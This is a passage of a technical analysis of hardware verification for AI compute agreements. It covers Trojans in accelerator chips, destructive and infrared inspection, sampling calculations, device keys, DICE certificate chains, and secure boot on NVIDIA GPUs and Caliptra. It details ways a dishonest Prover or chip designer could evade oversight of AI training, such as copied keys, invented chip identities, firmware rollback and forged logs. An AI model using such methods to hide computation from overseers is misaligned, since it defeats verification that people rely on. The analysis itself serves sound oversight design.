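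The claim does not hold for electron microscopes. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues used one to photograph a chip built on the same principle and could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. They had to strip the chip down to the contact layer, just above the transistors. Photographing this layer can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) accepts that the method works in theory but calls it extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs.

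In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) demonstrated a Trojan that can be as small as one added gate. It sits in an empty part of the finished layout and uses analog effects that digital simulation does not capture. They had a processor manufactured with the Trojan inside and ran five ordinary programs on it at six temperatures without triggering the Trojan. They doubted that a microscope would reveal the extra gate, because it looks almost the same as the others, and suggested searching near the circuits that matter most for security.

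A Verifier with the layout has a better chance than this suggests, because it can look for gates where there should be none. The blue team found all 16 added cells this way. However, those were ordinary library cells that nobody had tried to disguise.

Measuring a chip's power use or heat doesn't destroy the chip, but it is far less sensitive than destructive inspection. *Two Countermeasures* puts the detection limit at Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. In a chip with a billion gates, a Trojan of fewer than about 100,000 gates could go unnoticed. Designers can also add circuits that detect tampering, but the foundry makes those circuits too and could disable them.

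All these results assume an attacker with limited freedom. Dorschel and colleagues consider only swaps between cells in the same library, and write that no practical defence exists against an essentially unrestricted attacker. The limited attacker is a good model of a dishonest employee, but the unrestricted attacker is more realistic when a Verifier inspects the chips of a rival state that also controls the foundry.

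### The distance to a data-centre chip

The region that the blue team photographed on the 28 nm chip measured 0.962 mm². NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, has a die of 814 mm² with 80 billion transistors, made in a process several generations newer. If the time grew in proportion to the area, photographing one layer of an H100 would take

36 hours × 814 / 0.962 ≈ 30,500 hours,

or about three and a half years on one microscope. Smaller features need more magnification, so the real figure would probably be higher. Some newer accelerators also join two large dies in one package.

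False alarms also increase with the number of cells. At the 28 nm rates for replaced cells, a billion-cell chip would produce about 234,000 false alarms with the first method and about 62,000 with the second. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as they shrink in newer processes, although 28 nm was the smallest process they tested. Neural networks could help if there were enough images to train them, but *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that delayering and photographing even one chip takes so long that any single organisation would struggle to collect enough.

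*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on 7 nm layouts, which are closer to those of current accelerators, but the contest ended before manufacture. Four teams totalling 23 designers tried to leave no opening for a Trojan, while three specialists looked for ways to insert one. Even highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses. A tightly packed layout may hinder an attacker, but the Verifier would still need to inspect the silicon.

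Packaging adds work to the inspection because an accelerator's processor shares its package with stacks of memory dies. A thorough inspection would have to separate the dies and examine each one that could affect the log.

### How many chips to destroy

Nobody can use a chip again after delayering, so the Verifier can only take a sample. Let a be the share of chips that somebody has altered and d the probability that imaging finds the change in an altered chip. If the Verifier picks n chips at random from a large stock, the probability of finding at least one alteration is

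1 − (1 − a × d)ⁿ.

Suppose that 1% of the chips are altered and imaging never errs. For this probability to reach 95%, the Verifier needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

which means destroying 299 chips. If the alteration is in masks that the foundry used for every chip, a is 1 and a single chip is enough. The next table repeats the calculation for less reliable imaging.

| Chance of finding the change in an altered chip | Chips to destroy if 1% are altered | Chips to destroy if all are altered |
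|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1 |
| 90% | 332 | 2 |
| 50% | 598 | 5 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29 |
| 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The middle rows assume that misses are random, for instance because dust covered the altered cell in one chip but would not in the next. A swap between two cells that look identical belongs in the last row. The Verifier would miss it in every chip for the same reason, so destroying more chips would not help detect it.

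The 1% figure is the share of chips that a Prover with a million accelerators would have to alter to hide a training run on 10,000 of them. If the run needed only 1,000, the share would drop to 0.1%, and the Verifier would have to destroy 2,995 chips even with perfect imaging. The Verifier also has to choose the chips itself and keep control of them on the way to the laboratory, because otherwise the Prover could hand over unaltered ones.

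Inspecting a single chip is enough to detect altered masks only if the foundry used one set of masks. A foundry that expected inspections could print most chips with unaltered masks and a few with altered ones, so the Verifier would again need the larger sample.

Laboratory time is a bigger obstacle than the loss of the chips. Imaging one layer of one large die takes three and a half years of microscope time, so imaging one layer of each of 299 dies would take more than 1,000 years of microscope time. Nobody is likely to attempt this, so the Verifier has to examine less of each chip or find a faster imaging method.

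### Looking through the back of a packaged chip

Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, which the sensor in an ordinary digital camera can still detect. Huang removed the infrared filter from a camera, shone infrared lamps on the backs of chips and photographed the reflections from the lowest metal layer. The chips survive and can stay on their circuit boards, so the Verifier could inspect the chips that will remain in use instead of destroying other chips and inferring from those.

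The images are much coarser than those from an electron microscope. One pixel covered 1.67 micrometres on a touchscreen chip, and the sharpest image reached about 1.13 micrometres, close to the limit for this light. A gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera cannot show it clearly, but it does show the number and position of large blocks such as memories. Huang estimates that even in processes below 10 nm, one could measure a memory's size to within a few rows or columns.

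Infrared pictures could reveal that a packaging plant had mounted a different die, or that somebody had added a sizeable circuit. They would not show swapped cells or altered dopants. To catch smaller changes, Huang proposes combining the camera with a self-test that mixes in data from the chip's normal operation. A Trojan would need extra circuitry to fake the right answers, and the designer could make the test demanding enough that this circuitry would be visible in the picture. Huang has made a rough calculation for a 28 nm chip but has not tested the idea, and chips made on newer processes would need a more demanding test.

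The method works only if the back of the silicon is exposed, which is true of many packages once the cooling hardware is removed. In a stack of dies, the metal in the top die would hide the dies below. The Verifier also needs a reference image, and Huang's technique works best with open designs, where the inspector knows what the chip should contain.

X-ray ptychography uses high-energy X-rays to image a chip's transistors without damaging the chip. It needs a particle accelerator the size of a building, such as the Swiss Light Source, and few exist. The chips would have to travel there and back, and somebody could swap or alter them on the way.

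### Imaging less of the chip, faster

Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain parts of a chip, such as a separate security module if it has one. If the module were about the size of the region the blue team scanned on the 28 nm chip and took the same 36 hours, 299 chips would need about 10,800 hours of microscope time, and ten microscopes could finish in about six and a half weeks. A state could realistically do this, although a module made in a newer process would take longer per square millimetre.

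As in the design review, the Verifier would also have to check where the module connects to the rest of the chip, because the foundry could have made its change there instead.

For complete chips, which can have up to 100 layers, Baker and colleagues propose three ways of working in parallel. Technicians can strip many copies of a chip, each to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once. They can also photograph the same layer of several sampled chips at once. Finally, they can photograph parts of a single layer in parallel, using several electron beams or perhaps slicing the chip at right angles to its surface. Machines that write masks already use as many as 260,000 beams. All three approaches require more equipment and destroy more chips.

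Stripping each copy to a different layer works well for detecting altered masks, because every copy has the same change. It works badly when only 1% of chips are altered, because the Verifier sees only one layer of each chip. If the change is visible in just one of 100 layers, the Verifier needs 299 chips for each layer, or 29,900 in total.

### Watching the foundry or choosing another one

Inspectors could instead watch the chips being made. Baker and colleagues list oversight of manufacturing as an alternative or addition to delayering, and mark both as technically ambitious. Inspectors might check that the foundry received the reviewed layout file, compare the masks with it, count the mask sets and follow the wafers through production. Counting the mask sets would be particularly useful because it would help show whether one destroyed chip represents the rest. But inspectors would need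 access to a foundry's most valuable trade secrets for as long as production lasted, and they could not use this method to check the millions of accelerators that already exist.

Ordinary security at the foundry helps against a dishonest employee. Before spending money on microscopes, Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticating file transfers, strictly controlling who can open the files, and logging every change. These measures help less if the foundry's management or government is behind the alteration, because it also controls the logs.

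A trusted foundry would avoid most of these problems. Baker and colleagues mention the US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible model. But a foundry that the Pentagon trusts would not reassure China, and neither side can easily build a new foundry for the purpose. Yang and colleagues cite a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020.

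Splitting fabrication between two foundries is cheaper in principle. An untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds some of the wiring, so the first foundry doesn't know exactly what it is making. Yang and colleagues report research in which people who knew how layout software works reconstructed up to 96% of the missing wires. Splitting the chip at its lowest metal layer might stop the Trojan that Yang and colleagues designed, but the two halves would need an enormous number of tiny connections, and in 2016 nobody had shown a working chip made this way.

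A trusted foundry is more practical for equipment that the Verifier owns, such as the computers it uses to check the Prover's claims. Baker and colleagues note that the Verifier can buy these from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers.

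## Device keys and who can vouch for a chip's identity

Inspecting a chip's circuits does little good if someone else has a copy of its device key, which the chip uses to sign its logs. Suppose a Prover with 10,000 accelerators has copies of 1,000 of their keys. It can use those 1,000 chips for a forbidden run, discard their logs, and have an ordinary server sign 1,000 innocent logs with the copied keys. Inspectors would still receive a validly signed log for each of the 10,000 accelerators they counted.

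Some manufacturers deliberately give many devices the same key. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) describes phone makers loading one key into a large batch of phones, so that a phone can prove its model without revealing which individual phone it is. If AI chips shared a key this way, a verifier could tell only that some chip in the batch had signed a training log, and if the key leaked from one chip, the whole batch would be compromised.

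### How the secret gets into the chip

The most direct way to give a chip its key is injection, in which a computer at the factory generates the key and writes it into the chip. The factory could keep a copy, and so could anyone who broke into its computers. If the factory stores the keys in a database, one theft could expose the keys of every chip in a production run.

Alternatively, the chip can generate the key with its own random number generator and store it in fuses, tiny links that it can alter only once, so only the public key has to leave the chip. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes separate procedures for injection and self-generation. In Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, fixed start-up code on the chip generates the certificate request, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*.

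Having the chip generate its own key protects the key much better from a factory that tries to learn it than from a dishonest designer. The designer could make the supposedly random generator compute its output from the chip's serial number and a master secret, and then recalculate any chip's key. Richardson lists an openly acknowledged version of this arrangement, in which the silicon vendor and the factory derive a device's key from a secret they already share, so both can have the key.

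With a physically unclonable function (PUF), a chip doesn't store its key but derives it from small accidental differences between its transistors. For example, it can measure the value each memory cell takes when the power comes on. These readings vary a little, so the chip needs correction data from an initial reading, usually taken at the factory. Nobody can deliberately manufacture a second chip with the same pattern, but the key can be copied like any other number. Anyone who got the initial reading out of the chip could keep it, and the designer could build in a hidden way to read the pattern later.

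Caliptra partly defends against copying at the factory. Its circuits scramble the secret stored in the fuses with a key that is part of the chip design, so a factory worker who sees only the stored value does not have the final secret. However, the company that designed the chip knows the key. Version 2.0 of the Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) calls security during manufacturing critical for this secret but leaves it out of scope.

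For the switch systems in its GB200 NVL servers, NVIDIA states that only the component that signs the measurements holds its identity key. A Verifier cannot confirm this by examining the finished component, because copying a key leaves no trace there. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the extra problems that an untrusted designer creates, though they think these problems may be solvable.

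### Certificates and keys that depend on firmware

Even a secret device key doesn't show the Verifier that a chip is genuine until somebody connects the key to a genuine chip. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. Authorities usually form a chain, in which a root authority, whose public key the Verifier already has, certifies an intermediate authority, which may certify another one or the device itself. The Verifier checks each signature back to the root. The authorities see only the device's public key, so even an honest authority can certify a device whose private key somebody has copied.

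A chip with a certified key could still run altered firmware and sign whatever that firmware wrote. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a scheme that makes later keys depend on the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines a value that the chip derives from its device secret and a hash of the first code it measures. Many chips measure the first changeable code at this step:

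derived value = H(device secret ‖ H(first changeable code)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The chip uses the derived value as the starting point for a new key.

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Instead of a real hash function, add the device secret to the firmware's hash, square the sum and keep the remainder after dividing by 10,007. If the secret is 4,217 and the approved firmware's hash is 318, the derived value is

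(4,217 + 318)² mod 10,007 = 1,840.

If the Prover changes the firmware and its hash becomes 319, the same chip gets

(4,217 + 319)² mod 10,007 = 904.

A second chip with the secret 5,880 and the approved firmware gets

(5,880 + 318)² mod 10,007 = 8,338.

The toy formula is not secure, but with a real hash function the altered firmware could not calculate the approved firmware's value without the device secret. The hardware therefore has to block access to the secret before any firmware runs. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* requires that changeable software never have access to it.

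Each start-up stage can repeat the calculation for the next one, using its own derived value in place of the device secret. This adds little delay. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra boots and generates its DICE keys and certificates in less than 200 milliseconds.

### Two NVIDIA certificate chains

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a complete six-level DICE chain for the BlueField-3, a network processor that handles a server's data traffic and does not train models.

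| Level | What the certificate identifies | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | NVIDIA's root authority | The software image supplied for the device |
| L2 | An intermediate authority | The same image |
| L3 | A further intermediate authority | The same image |
| L4 | The individual device | NVIDIA provisions it in production, in write-protected memory |
| L5 | The hardware configuration and first changeable firmware | The device makes it during boot and keeps it in volatile memory |
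| L6 | The firmware that runs after start-up | The device makes it during boot and keeps it in volatile memory |

L5 and L6 each contain a hash of what they identify, and the device signs its measurements with the private key that belongs to L6. If the Prover changes the later firmware, the device can still make a valid L6 certificate, but with a different key and hash, so the Verifier also has to compare the hash with a reference value. Altered first-stage firmware might write a false hash into L6, but under DICE the hardware has already measured that firmware, so the hash in L5 would not match its reference value. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the same six levels for another networking product, the ConnectX-9 adapter.

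NVIDIA documents its GPUs less fully. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) works out how the H100 proves its identity from patents, driver code and certificates intercepted on a working machine. The H100's certificate chain has five certificates. The root, model and provisioner certificates belong to NVIDIA's authorities and come with the driver. The other two come from the GPU. The provisioner authority signs the device certificate, which identifies the individual GPU. The GPU uses its device key to sign the certificate for its attestation key, which in turn signs its reports.

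Gu and colleagues found that the H100's device key is stored in fuses that NVIDIA burns during manufacturing, and that only one security processor on the GPU can read them. A factory computer or the chip itself could have generated a key stored in fuses, so we can't tell from its location who might have a copy. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, as in DICE.

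The software that checks an H100 replaces the root certificate from the driver with its own stored copy. Otherwise, a Prover who tampered with the driver could supply a false root and a matching chain of false certificates. This precaution does not protect against NVIDIA, which controls the real root. On the newer Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA appears to have moved some start-up work between the internal processors, so the details of their chain may differ.

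### The invented chip

A designer who controls the certificate authority can issue a valid identity to a chip that doesn't exist. The designer generates a key pair on an ordinary server, makes up a serial number and signs a certificate for them with the authority's key. A program on the server then performs the DICE calculations with an invented device secret and the approved firmware's real hash, and can produce correctly signed reports and any log the Prover wants. Every signature leads back to the genuine root because the authority issued the certificate.

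The Prover could enter 1,000 such identities in the Verifier's register in place of 1,000 real accelerators, as it could with 1,000 copied keys. The real accelerators could then do forbidden work while the program wrote logs showing only permitted work. If a state runs chips designed by a rival, the designer could use an invented identity to forge evidence that the state committed a violation. When Google trains on its own TPUs, a Verifier that relied on Google's authority would let the Prover certify itself.

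People below the top of the designer's organisation might be able to do this too. For one type of switch tray, NVIDIA has separate intermediate authorities for each manufacturing facility, which certify the devices directly. Anyone who gained control of one facility's authority could certify a switch tray that doesn't exist, without using the root key. If GPU production works similarly, the Verifier has to consider the security of every such facility.

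### Counting, logging and witnessing

The Verifier could require a public log of every device certificate and reject any chip whose certificate is missing from it. Some web browsers already apply a similar rule to website certificates. The designer could still log a certificate for an invented chip, but the foundry's customers and rival governments could see the total number of certificates. If the log listed 1,010,000 accelerators and the foundry had made only a million, at least 10,000 of the identities would be false.

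The comparison depends on an independent production count, and faulty chips could hide a small excess. A chip might receive its certificate and then fail a final test. If somebody kept its key, software could still use the chip's identity after the chip was scrapped. The Verifier would want such certificates revoked.

NVIDIA now publishes much less. For its VR NVL switch trays, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* gives the fingerprints of one root and five intermediate authorities, but lists no individual devices. NVIDIA also runs an online service that reports whether a device certificate is still valid. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, each request must specify a certificate, so the service does not help determine how many exist.

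Comparing the register with the number of accelerators in the building would reveal surplus identities, but it would miss 1,000 invented chips registered in place of 1,000 real ones, because the total would be the same. Baker and colleagues suggest a related check on computing time. Each workload certificate, a chip's signed record of a computation, would state how much computing the work took, and the Prover would have to account for the known capacity of all its chips. The Prover can have an invented chip report any number of hours of innocent work, so this check also works only if the identities are real.

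Inspectors therefore need to match identities to individual chips. They could pick an accelerator at random, disconnect it from the network and have it sign a fresh random number with its registered key. Disconnecting it prevents it from forwarding the number to a program that holds an invented key. If 10% of the registered identities were invented, testing 29 accelerators would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The test does not damage the chips, so inspectors could test many more.

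This test would not detect a copied key, because the real accelerator also has the key. To prevent copying, inspectors could watch each chip generate its key at the factory and record the public keys. They could also check that no factory computer supplies the secrets. But they could not see whether the chip's random number generator is predictable, and these inspections would not help with accelerators already in use.

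Adding new randomness after delivery is more promising. Caliptra can derive a second identity key from the device secret and "field entropy", random bits that the owner burns into fuses when the chip arrives. Someone who stole the device secret in the supply chain would lack these bits. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared data-centre standards, lets an owner issue its own certificate for the second key.

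The specification is meant for data-centre operators who distrust the supply chain, but here the operator is the Prover. If the Prover chose all the bits and the designer had kept the device secret, they could calculate the key together. The Verifier would therefore have to supply some of the bits, through equipment that the Prover cannot read. The Prover could supply others, so that the Verifier and the designer could not forge a log together. The Prover and the Verifier would still have to trust that the chip was designed and fabricated to mix in the bits as specified without leaking them.

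After testing a chip, the Verifier could issue its own certificate for the new key. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips in a cluster could require such a certificate from one another, to keep out chips that lack the logging protocol. The Open Compute Project points out that whoever issues the new certificate still relies on the vendor's authority when issuing it, perhaps along with other evidence that the device is genuine. A leak of the vendor's authority key a year later would not affect the new certificate.

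Current hardware varies in whether it allows certificates from anyone other than the manufacturer. The BlueField-3 has spare slots for customers' certificate chains, but NVIDIA does not support anyone else's attestation certificates on the external roots of trust it uses in some systems.

### When a device key leaks

When a key leaks, the authority has to revoke the key's certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Anyone checking a log can then ask the authority whether the certificate has been revoked. The software that checks an H100 does this for each certificate in the chain. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a warning that appears if NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, a revocation that it can later lift.

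A leaked key can be revoked only after somebody notices the leak. Two different logs from one chip for the same hours would be strong evidence of a leak, but a careful Prover would suppress the real log and submit only the forged one. The date of the leak also matters, because whoever has the key can backdate forged logs. The Verifier can limit the damage by regularly collecting logs or their hashes and recording when each arrived. Logs it received before the leak then remain usable.

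Some leaked keys are harder to replace than others. If a firmware flaw exposed a key that DICE derived from that firmware, installing corrected firmware changes the firmware's hash and automatically gives the chip a new key, as Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains. Anyone who copied the old key can still use it, so the Verifier also has to reject the old certificate. Reinstalling the old firmware would restore the old key on the chip. The Open Compute Project calls changing the key through a firmware update "deactivation" to distinguish it from revocation, which is meant to be permanent.

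If the secret in a chip's fuses leaks, new firmware does not help, because anyone who has the secret can calculate the new keys too. The chip needs fresh field entropy, if it has unused fuses for this, or the Verifier has to stop accepting its logs. A leak of an intermediate authority's key is worse, because nobody could tell the real chips that authority had certified from fake ones. The Verifier might have to retest all the chips certified by that authority, except those that already had certificates from the Verifier.

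NVIDIA decides which of its certificates to revoke, and its own servers answer revocation queries. A dishonest designer could choose not to revoke the certificate for a copied key. It could also revoke the certificates of a rival country's accelerators, which would keep computing but could no longer prove that they were following the rules. The Verifier can keep its own list of rejected keys and add any that it discovers have leaked, but it may never learn of a leak that only the designer knows about.

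## How a chip starts only signed firmware

If the Prover can run its own firmware on the chip, it can use the device key to sign a false log, even if nobody has copied the key. The chip therefore has to reject unapproved firmware every time it starts, because most firmware sits in memory that the Prover can rewrite.

### From power-on to the next stage

When the power comes on, a processor on the chip runs the boot ROM, the start-up code that the foundry builds into the silicon. Microchip's *Boot ROM* describes a short one, 64 kilobytes long, that always runs at power-on and checks the program stored in flash memory before anything else happens.

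To check a signature, the boot ROM needs the signer's public key. The firmware file usually includes that key, and the chip stores only a hash of it in fuses. This saves space, since a common type of public key is 3,072 bits long and its hash can be 384 bits. The boot ROM hashes the key in the file and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, it hashes the firmware and uses the key to check the signature against that hash.

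Small numbers show how the check works in RSA, a widely used signature scheme. Suppose the public key is the pair (3,233, 17), the firmware's hash is 2,790 and the signature is 65. The boot ROM calculates

65¹⁷ mod 3,233 = 2,790,

which equals the hash, so the signature is valid. The signer found the number 65 with a secret number, 2,753, because 2,790²⁷⁵³ mod 3,233 = 65. If the Prover changes the firmware and its hash becomes 2,791, the old signature no longer fits, and the Prover needs the secret number to make a new one. Anyone can work out the secret from a key this small by splitting 3,233 into 53 × 61. Nobody knows how to do that with ordinary computers for a 3,072-bit key, which has about 925 digits.

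The Prover could also make its own key pair, sign its own firmware and put its own public key in the file. The signature would then be valid, but the key's hash would not match the one in the fuses.

If both checks succeed, the boot ROM must remove any privileges the firmware should not have before handing over control. Open Secura documents a boot ROM for OpenTitan that locks down peripheral circuits after checking the signature and before jumping to the new code. Once running, the firmware checks the next stage in the same way that the boot ROM checked the firmware.

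Debug ports need a lock too. Engineers use them during development to halt a processor and read or change its memory. If a port were open, the Prover could wait until the signature check succeeded and then replace the approved code. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's specification for the open root of trust, classifies any chip with an open debug port as insecure. When the port opens, Caliptra clears its keys and replaces the device secret with a publicly known debug value. Only a full restart returns the chip to the locked state.

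Baker and colleagues think a firmware update could probably remove the option to turn off secure boot, but they note that hardware companies have tried this before and left exploitable flaws.

### NVIDIA's security processor

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs follow this pattern, starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a small processor called the FSP starts from boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the server's main processor. By the time the server loads its GPU driver, the FSP has finished its own secure boot. The driver then sends the FSP the location of the next firmware, with a hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts this firmware, which checks and loads the firmware of a larger processor, the GPU System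 Processor (GSP).

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the GPU must already hold something to check the key against, presumably a hash in fuses or ROM. The documentation gives neither this value nor its location. Some systems add a Microchip controller outside the GPU, and Gu and colleagues report that both this controller and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware.

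The kernel documentation describes the FSP as a "dedicated security processor", and comments in driver code from NVIDIA (2026) confirm that it handles secure boot on Hopper and the later Blackwell generation. Baker and colleagues' finding that NVIDIA's GPUs lack a hardware security module is therefore wrong, or at least badly incomplete, for these two generations. They have a point if a security module must do nothing except security, because the FSP also handles requests to read or change the GPU's settings, including error correction in memory and the links between GPUs.

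The FSP is a much smaller target for a Verifier's design review and microscopy than a whole GPU. NVIDIA would have to disclose the FSP's design and its position on the die. The Verifier would also have to examine how the FSP controls the GSP, since logging firmware might well run on the GSP.

The FSP can change some of a GPU's settings without a firmware update, so two GPUs with identical firmware may behave differently. One such setting turns Confidential Computing on or off. A Verifier who knows only the firmware's hash does not know which settings were active.

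Public accounts also disagree about part of the start-up process. The kernel documentation and NVIDIA's comments leave an older security processor, SEC2, out of the process on Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues inferred from the driver code that SEC2 could start the GSP on Blackwell. Both routes may exist, but outsiders cannot observe the hand-off because it takes place inside the GPU.

### Refusing firmware and recording it

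In secure boot, each stage starts the next only if its signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next one and then starts it, whether or not anybody has approved it. A common way to keep the record is to combine each new hash with the previous ones:

new record = H(old record ‖ H(next stage)),

written in the same notation as the DICE formula. Later firmware can add to this record but cannot restore an earlier value without restarting the chip. The record becomes useful when somebody compares it with a reference value, the result that approved firmware should produce.

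Suppose a designer signed version 4 of an accelerator's firmware, which has no logging, and later signed version 5, which does. The Verifier has reviewed version 5 and accepts only its hash. If the Prover installs version 4, secure boot lets it start because the designer's signature is valid. The Verifier can still detect the switch because the hash in the measured-boot record doesn't match version 5's.

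Suppose the Verifier's engineers find a mistake in version 5 and compile a corrected version 6. They add its hash to their list, but the designer has not signed version 6. A chip with secure boot does not start it, while a chip with only measured boot starts it and records a hash that the Verifier accepts.

Secure boot enforces the designer's decisions about which firmware may run, even in a building that no inspector knows about. Measured boot lets the Verifier check firmware against its own list, but it doesn't block any firmware, and it helps only if the chip sends someone its record of what it loaded. A Verifier who distrusts the designer would want a chip that does both.

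### Old firmware with a valid signature

The boot ROM cannot reliably detect that the designer no longer approves version 4, and the designer cannot recall every copy of the file. The Prover could therefore switch back to version 4 between inspections.

An anti-rollback counter prevents this. Each firmware file carries a security version number, covered by the signature, and the chip keeps a minimum number in fuses. The chip starts the firmware only if

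the signature is valid and firmware number ≥ number in fuses.

Nobody can restore a burned fuse, so the minimum firmware version that the chip accepts can only rise. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* lists 128 bits of fuse data for the minimum version of Caliptra's main firmware. If each increase burns one fuse, the designer can raise that minimum 128 times.

The fuses that store the minimum firmware version have to be burned on each chip. If version 5 raises the minimum the first time it runs, a Prover that never installs version 5 keeps a chip that accepts version 4. The Verifier therefore needs to know both the minimum stored in the chip and the version running at inspection. Caliptra puts both numbers in the certificate for its first changeable firmware. The certificate also contains a hash of several settings, including whether a fuse has disabled anti-rollback.

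Another gap is that the designer chooses the version numbers. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* says the project increases them when it fixes security-critical problems. The numbers are still zero for every release listed, from 1.0 to 2.1, so they would not stop a chip from going back to an earlier release. A designer that added logging might not consider the previous version insecure and might not increase the number. The chip would then accept both versions, so an agreement that relied on logging would have to require the increase.

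Owners have reason to dislike these counters, which stop them from returning to an old release if a new one makes their chips crash or run slowly. A counter also does not protect against the signer, which can sign a new version that omits logging and give it a higher number.

Anyone who steals the signing key can do the same. Caliptra therefore supports several signing keys, with their hashes in the fuses. If one key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke it and use the next. Here too, the revocation has to reach every chip, and the Prover may prefer to keep a chip that still accepts the stolen key.

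### Caliptra inside a larger chip

Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project in 2022. Each company that adopts Caliptra builds it into a larger chip, where it can work in two ways.

In passive mode, Caliptra checks the signature only on its own firmware. Its boot ROM and the larger chip's boot ROM start at the same time. The larger chip waits for a ready signal, then fetches the first changeable firmware. If that firmware belongs to Caliptra, the larger chip passes it to Caliptra for checking. The larger chip fetches and checks all other firmware itself, and sends Caliptra a hash of it before running it. Caliptra's boot ROM can hold up to eight of these hashes before its main firmware starts. If the larger chip exceeds that limit, it must disable attestation until the next full restart.

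Caliptra 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra has more control. The start-up then goes as follows.

1. At power-on, Caliptra's boot ROM starts alongside the boot ROM of a control unit, a second small processor that runs firmware specific to the chip.
2. Another component on the circuit board sends in Caliptra's firmware. The boot ROM checks its signature, records its hash and starts it.
3. Caliptra receives a manifest for the rest of the chip's firmware, checks it and records its hash.
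4. Caliptra authorises the control unit's main firmware and lets the control unit run it.
5. The control unit fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each piece.

On an accelerator, the logging firmware would probably arrive in step 5. Checking it would then depend on the control unit, whose firmware comes from the chip's designer. If the control unit's firmware started another piece of firmware without requesting authorization from Caliptra, Caliptra might never detect it. The specification's list of threats includes a larger chip that sends manipulated measurements to Caliptra, but the space for a countermeasure is blank. A Verifier would have to review the control unit's firmware and circuits along with Caliptra.

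Caliptra's own firmware needs two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. If the chip's fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra rejects firmware that the owner has not signed. This would help a state that runs accelerators designed by a rival, because the rival could not replace Caliptra's firmware without the state's signature. It does not help the Verifier much, since the owner is the Prover. Other ways to share control over signing include giving a Verifier one of the signatures.

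Caliptra is small enough for a thorough review. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in cryptographic accelerators and circuits that store and move keys. That is of the same order as the 28 nm chip that Puschner's team inspected, which had about 1.5 million cells. Outside firms carry out formal verification for each release, according to the post.

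### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

The newest listed release is Caliptra 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced on 15 October 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2026) advertised talks about the upcoming version 2.2 for a conference in mid-October 2026. The additions in version 2.2 include a USB connection for delivering firmware at start-up.

There is much less evidence about finished products. In its post, Microsoft claims "broad adoption" of Caliptra but names no chip. Axiado integrates Caliptra into a processor that manages servers, not an AI accelerator. AMD (2026) advertises "advanced security" for its MI400 accelerators. Converge Digest reported that they would support the Open Compute Project's form of attestation, but a chip can do so without containing Caliptra.

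As of October 2026, no maker appears to have publicly named an accelerator that ships with Caliptra, although all four founding companies design accelerators. Some accelerators may contain it without any announcement. CHIPS Alliance has an audit for companies that want to use the Caliptra trademark, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) reports a conference talk on how to prepare the circuit design, boot ROM and firmware documents for it. A public list of the chips that passed would help a Verifier identify accelerators that contain Caliptra.

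### From readable source to signed file

To find out what a signed file does, the Verifier would want to read its source code, which programmers write. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the chip runs. The designer signs the binary, but the signature doesn't show whether the binary was compiled from the source code that the designer showed the Verifier.

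Reproducible builds make that connection. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds often differ in trivial ways, for example because the compiler inserts the date or processes files in a different order. Programmers can remove these differences, and volunteers have done so for most of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. If the firmware's build is reproducible, the Verifier can build the firmware itself and compare the result with the designer's file, leaving out the signature. This is easier than repeating the translation of a chip design, where the tools rely on random variation.

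Outsiders can rebuild the firmware only if the designer discloses the source code and the build tools. The Caliptra project publishes the source code of its boot ROM and firmware. NVIDIA distributes the GSP's firmware as a binary without the source, so outsiders can hash it but cannot rebuild it.

A designer could also show the Verifier one firmware build and secretly sign another for a favoured customer. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense plan to present a partial remedy at the October 2026 conference, according to CHIPS Alliance. They propose recording each firmware package in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, and a machine could prove which packages it had started. The proposal is for the controllers that manage servers, but the same idea could apply to accelerators.

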